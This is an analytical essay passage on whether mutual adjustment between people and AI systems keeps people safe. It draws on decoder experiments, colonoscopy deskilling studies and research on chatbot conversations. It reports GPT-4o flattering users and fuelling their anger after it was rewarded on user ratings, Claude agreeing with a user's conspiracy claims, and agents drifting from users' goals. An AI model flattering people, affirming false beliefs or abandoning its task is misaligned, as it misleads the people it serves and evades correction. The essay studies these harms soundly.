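Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, attached 64 electrodes to the forearms of 14 people, who used their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. A *decoder*, in this case a grid of weights, converted the 64 signals into the cursor's velocity. It began each five-minute trial with random weights. About every 18 seconds it calculated the weights D* that would have been best for the most recent data, and moved part of the way towards them:

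D_new = αD_old + (1 − α)D*.

Here α is the share of the old decoder kept in the new one, so a high α means slow learning. The slow decoder had an α of 0.75 and the fast one 0.25.

People's tracking improved during the trials, but significantly more with the slow decoder. In pilot tests, an α of 0.5 had done no noticeable harm, so the harm seems to begin somewhere between 0.5 and 0.25. Madduri suggests that random fluctuations in muscle activity affect a slow decoder less. It also gives the user something steadier to learn. After three updates, which take just under a minute, the slow decoder retains 42 per cent of its original weights and the fast one less than 2 per cent.

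A fast machine helped people in the bar game but hindered them in the decoder experiment. The copying machine changed its position quickly but always followed the same rule, so people could learn what to expect. The fast decoder kept changing its rule. Ashby's uniselector had a similar problem if it stepped too soon.

*Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*, a dissertation on the same kind of interface, also favours gradual change. Standard methods for choosing which signals a decoder uses often made live control worse, because the choice was unstable. A method that limited how abruptly the choice could change made control steadier.

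Madduri also varied how strongly the decoder's cost function penalised large weights. A higher penalty produced smaller weights, so the same muscle activity moved the cursor less. Tracking error was about the same with either penalty, but Madduri estimated that people put in more effort with the higher one. Some people worked harder to keep the cursor moving as fast as before, some let it slow down, and others did a bit of both.

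Two settings can therefore give the same joint performance but divide the work differently. Tracking error alone would give an engineer no reason to prefer either. More work is not always bad for the user, though. Madduri's supervisor, Sam Burden, suggests that a rehabilitation interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction (Gillam 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, which reports the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*).

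### Whose behaviour changed?

The estimate of effort depends on a model of how the user turns what they see on the screen into muscle activity. Madduri calls this model the *encoder* and estimated it by fitting a straight-line relationship to 20 seconds of data at a time. By this measure, users also changed their behaviour less during a trial when the decoder was fast.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that such data cannot, in general, show how the user is adapting. The decoder affects where the cursor goes, which affects what the user sees and therefore the data used in the estimate. Waggoner proves that a user who never changes and one who does can produce identical estimates.

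Conversely, a fixed habit can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose someone always tenses disproportionately hard when the cursor is far from the target. A straight line fitted to large errors will be steeper than one fitted to small errors, so the slope will fall as the decoder improves and the errors shrink, even though the person's habit stays the same.

Waggoner concludes that the experiment supports claims about the joint system but not about the user alone. Ashby similarly warned against crediting the nervous system with properties of the whole. The objection doesn't affect the finding that slow decoders gave better tracking, because tracking was measured by comparing the cursor directly with the target. Separate evidence indicates that people learned something. Each person went through the same eight decoder conditions twice, and their errors were lower the second time, even though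 the decoder started afresh in every trial.

The finding about effort is more open to doubt, because it depends on the size of the estimated encoder. Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder, independent of anything the user does, and seeing how the user responds. This resembles Ashby's procedure for testing whether one variable affects another. A simpler check for effort would be to compare total muscle activity under the two penalties, since the electrodes record it without any model of the user.

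## People and AI systems as a coupled pair: testing the argument

Madduri's volunteers spent only five minutes at a time with each decoder, but many people now consult AI systems every day about their work, health and relationships. They change their habits to suit the system, and its developer changes the system partly in response to what they do. Someone might hope that all this adjustment makes the arrangement safe. As an argument, the hope runs like this:

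1. A person and an AI system form one coupled whole.
2. Each has essential variables.
3. Each changes when its own essential variables are in danger.
4. The pair therefore settles only when both are within their limits.
5. So a settled pair is safe for the person.

The reasoning is valid if "safe" means only that the person's essential variables are within their limits. The fourth premise follows from the third by Ashby's veto, because a party whose essential variables were out of bounds would still be changing. But the third premise has to hold for every serious harm. If even one such harm makes neither the person nor the machine change, the pair can settle while that harm continues.

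### The case for mutual adjustment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Shen (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and objected that researchers often treat alignment as a fixed, one-way task in which the machine has to match the human. Shen's framework adds a second direction, helping people and societies adapt their thinking and behavior to AI.

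This is sensible because people often find out what they want from a tool only by using it, so a system that matched their first wishes perfectly would soon be out of date. Wang and colleagues also give people a place in the machine's slow loop by letting their agent turn to a human when it keeps straying.

But mutual adjustment can settle at many different points. In the bar game, people and an algorithm adjusted to each other and settled at the algorithm's optimum. We can infer safety from adjustment only if the premises about essential variables and triggers also hold.

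### How users change a model

The best evidence for the hopeful argument is probably an episode from April 2025, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

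OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

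So the machine side did change, within days, because of how it behaved toward people. But OpenAI's checks before the release had been mostly favorable. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

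The episode also shows that the developer is part of the system, along with the person and the model. Within a conversation, the person and the model respond to each other directly, as in Ashby's fast loop. The slow loop, which changes the model's settings, runs through the developer, who combines the reactions of a huge number of people and decides what those reactions mean. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

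One person's distress barely changes a total like that. Suppose an update pleases one user in ten and seriously harms one in a thousand, and the developer adds a point for each pleased user and subtracts ten for each harmed one. With 500 million users, the update gains 50 million points and loses 5 million, so it looks like a success even though it has seriously harmed half a million people. In a trial with 10,000 users, it would harm about ten, who would be easy to miss.

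We could save the first premise by counting the developer and all the other users as part of the whole, since Ashby's theorem holds for any number of parts. But this makes the conclusion less useful, because the theorem describes a whole at equilibrium, and this one is seldom in that state. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A user who has adapted to one version may soon have to adapt to another, for reasons unrelated to them.

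Users as a group are in a stronger position than any single user, because the company needs their business. They are therefore better protected against faults that many people notice, such as blatant flattery, than against harms that are rare or hard to see.

### What an AI system would have to keep within limits

A chatbot has no body to keep alive, so it is unclear what its essential variables would be. For the agents that Wang and colleagues describe, the essential variable would be how close the agent is to its current goal.

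One suggestion for an agent that writes software is to keep a record of the original specification, the finished and remaining items, and the failing checks. The agent would reread this record every 20 to 50 steps, and its slow loop would act if the same checks kept failing.

On this account, an agent is in danger when its task is going badly, and the user's welfare matters only if the specification includes it. Suppose a student asks an agent to write an essay every week. The agent meets its specification each time, so it has no reason to change anything, even though the student gets less practice at writing.

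An agent can also lose the user's goal without detecting a problem. Wang and colleagues describe one that sets out to study the theoretical limits of AI reasoning and drifts, by steps that each seem reasonable, into comparing prompts. By then the diluted goal has become normal, and the agent may be well within bounds by its own measure even though it has stopped doing what the user asked.

Another candidate is the score that a model receives in training. Wang and colleagues treat the reward model, the program that supplies this score, as a regulator of the AI system, and argue that the reward model's accuracy limits how far the system can improve. But a low score does the model no obvious harm. The developer fits Ashby's definition better because it can run out of money or lose its reputation.

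The person's veto depends only on the person's own triggers, so it works even if the machine has no essential variables. But if the person's trouble does not affect any essential variable in the machine, nothing triggers the machine to join the search for something better. It is then like the unit in the earlier example that stayed within its limits while its partner searched forever.

### A drop that the doctors could not feel

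The hopeful argument depends most on people changing when something important to them is in danger. Colonoscopy is a good test of this because doctors keep records of how well they perform it. During the procedure, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

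Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, but only on some days, because the centres were in a trial that switched it on or off by date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

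The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it.

An endoscopist could hardly have noticed this from experience. A missed adenoma causes no pain, and nothing alerts the doctor to it. Each doctor averaged 34 colonoscopies without AI in the second period. At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who work at one of the centres, told The Hospitalist that they had expected only a small effect. The researchers collected the records after the six months ended.

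There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures nearly doubled, and the mix of patients changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The drop was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study.

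It's also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. Doctors found almost exactly as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

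| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning. But some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the inexperienced doctors may have been improving with practice anyway, which could hide a loss. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, although the two studies used different measures.

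Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that the loss may be temporary. In that case, the doctors would have lost some attention rather than skill, and their attention would recover after a while without AI.

The Polish figures give little support to the view that unaided skill no longer matters if the AI is always there. A comment published by the Science Media Centre puts this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That was more than they found without it in the same period, but no more than they had found before it was introduced.

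If the Polish result is even partly right, the third premise fails here. The detection rate fell, and neither the doctors nor the AI changed in response. The patients had even less chance to object, because someone with a missed adenoma may learn of it only years later, if at all.

### Conversations that people like

A chatbot can affect what a person believes as well as what they can do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

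By this standard, losing a skill is not always a harm. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go if they have satellite navigation. But they would be harmed by losing the ability to judge whether a friend is treating them badly.

The researchers used other Claude models to rate each conversation so they could study private chats without reading them. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what a person values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, a user said they were the target of a conspiracy, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built further claims on that agreement. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than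 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average. Often this was because they regretted what they had done. For example, some people sent a partner a message that Claude had written and then said "it wasn't me".

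Regret works as a trigger, though it may come after the relationship has suffered. A false belief often triggers nothing, because the person thinks it is true. Some users ended relationships or lost money because of such beliefs, and most of them still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation. A developer who relied on their ratings would conclude that nothing was wrong.

These findings are limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. They may have liked Claude's warmth rather than its bad judgement. Relying on advice can also be reasonable, as it is with a good doctor. The models that rated the conversations made mistakes, so the percentages are rough.

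The low rates also suggest that most conversations do no harm of this kind. But the hopeful argument is that a settled pair is always safe, not just usually. Signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Even if the models were wrong about half of these, hundreds of people had been misled, and many of them had no wish to change course.

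Training does not necessarily make this worse. Developers often use a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, to reward an AI system during training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers and sampled 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The preference model therefore did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did not counteract it either.

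### When the machine side needs people less

Any influence users have comes largely from developers needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this kind of influence could fade across a whole society. As AI systems take over more work in the economy, culture and government, those institutions would depend less on people, and people would find it harder to keep them working for human ends. This could happen without any AI system being hostile or making a sudden leap in ability.

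In the earlier pair of units, a unit with little effect on its partner came to harm long before the partner began to search. Likewise, if AI systems come to depend less on people, people will have to be in worse trouble before the systems respond.

A weak effect also made that pair easier to stabilise. The less the machine side depends on people, the easier it is for the two to settle, and the less their settling shows about how people are doing. Similarly, a strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a factory that can run without them will stay stable while they stand outside.

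Sharma and colleagues suggest there may be an earlier stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the AI shifts these teams' work away from what their human members value, important work could drift from human values while people are still doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That could well be false. AI needs power stations, chip factories and a functioning economy, and a society in which most people had lost their income might not keep these going. In that case the machine side would still depend on people, and harm to them would eventually disrupt it too, though this may happen too late to help the people who are harmed first.

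Another reply is that people can keep influence over institutions that no longer need their work. Pensioners, for example, can vote and have legal claims on their former employers. This is a good reply as long as someone enforces the claims. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable either, and they call for international coordination, regulation and ways to strengthen human influence.

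### What would protect the weaker party

The hopeful argument fails where harm triggers no change or triggers change only in the person. Four things would help: triggers tied to what matters to the weaker party, triggers that change the machine as well as the person, time to respond, and a way to leave.

A trigger that responds to what matters often has to come from outside the pair, and it may need data from many people. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one would require about 820 colonoscopies before it and 820 after. An endoscopist who did 34 without AI every three months would take about six years to do the second 820. The four centres together had nearly enough after three months.

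Medical researchers have already tried this in the Norwegian trial, which took its data from a national register that routinely records how often endoscopists find polyps. For chatbots, Sharma and colleagues have shown that a developer can look for harm directly instead of relying on ratings, and OpenAI said after its rollback that it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. Sharma and colleagues also propose training models on how users fare in the long run and having AI systems check in with users periodically. A check-in would probably reveal regret, but a person with a false belief may report that everything is fine.

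Somebody then has to decide which beliefs are false and which choices are not really the user's own, and, as with adapted preferences, this gives power to whoever decides. Triggers of this sort are safest where there is something definite to measure, such as a detection rate, because that is easier to agree on than what makes a good life.

A measurement protects people only if something changes as a result. If a register shows that a doctor is finding fewer adenomas, a clinic may send the doctor for training and leave the AI as it is, so only the doctor adapts. In OpenAI's rollback, the AI changed instead. The company also promised to block future releases over bad behaviour, even when users in trials liked the model. The expert testers' unease, which did not stop the April release, would then trigger a block.

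Approval gates, which Wang and colleagues recommend for agents, do part of this job. They require an agent to be highly confident and a human to approve before the agent runs a command that could destroy data. Developers increasingly build them into agents. A gate can stop a harmful action, but it doesn't change the settings that produced it, and it covers only actions that someone has classed as dangerous.

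Some harms take months to appear. OpenAI's update reached everyone in two days. Blatant flattery could be caught in the days that followed, but the rollout was far too fast to reveal a loss of skill over three months. The Polish centres' trial used a better method, switching the AI on and off by date to give the researchers a comparison. OpenAI has said that it will sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, which could also give slow harms time to appear if the trials last long enough.

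But patients would lose the benefits of AI while a release was delayed. With AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about one more patient in every thirteen. A slow release makes most sense where the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse.

A way out can make a dangerous search much safer. In the earlier calculation, a searcher with a one in a hundred chance of success at each trial survived 17 per cent of the time. If it can escape nine out of ten of the failures that would have killed it, and then try again, its chance of survival rises to 67 per cent, even though its chance of success at each trial is unchanged.

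The Norwegian results suggest that endoscopists can still work well without AI, since their performance held up once it was gone. Days without AI were apparently not enough to maintain the Polish doctors' skills, because their detection rate fell on those days. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers how doctors should maintain their competence as well as acquire it.

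Leaving is harder for people who depend on a chatbot. In about a quarter of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. These users can close the app at any time, but they may have nobody else to turn to. People also can't simply leave an economy that runs on AI.

People who leave also stop giving ratings. If the developer relies only on ratings from those who stay, those ratings may improve because the people it harmed have left. The option to leave therefore protects those who stay only if the developer also finds out who left and why.
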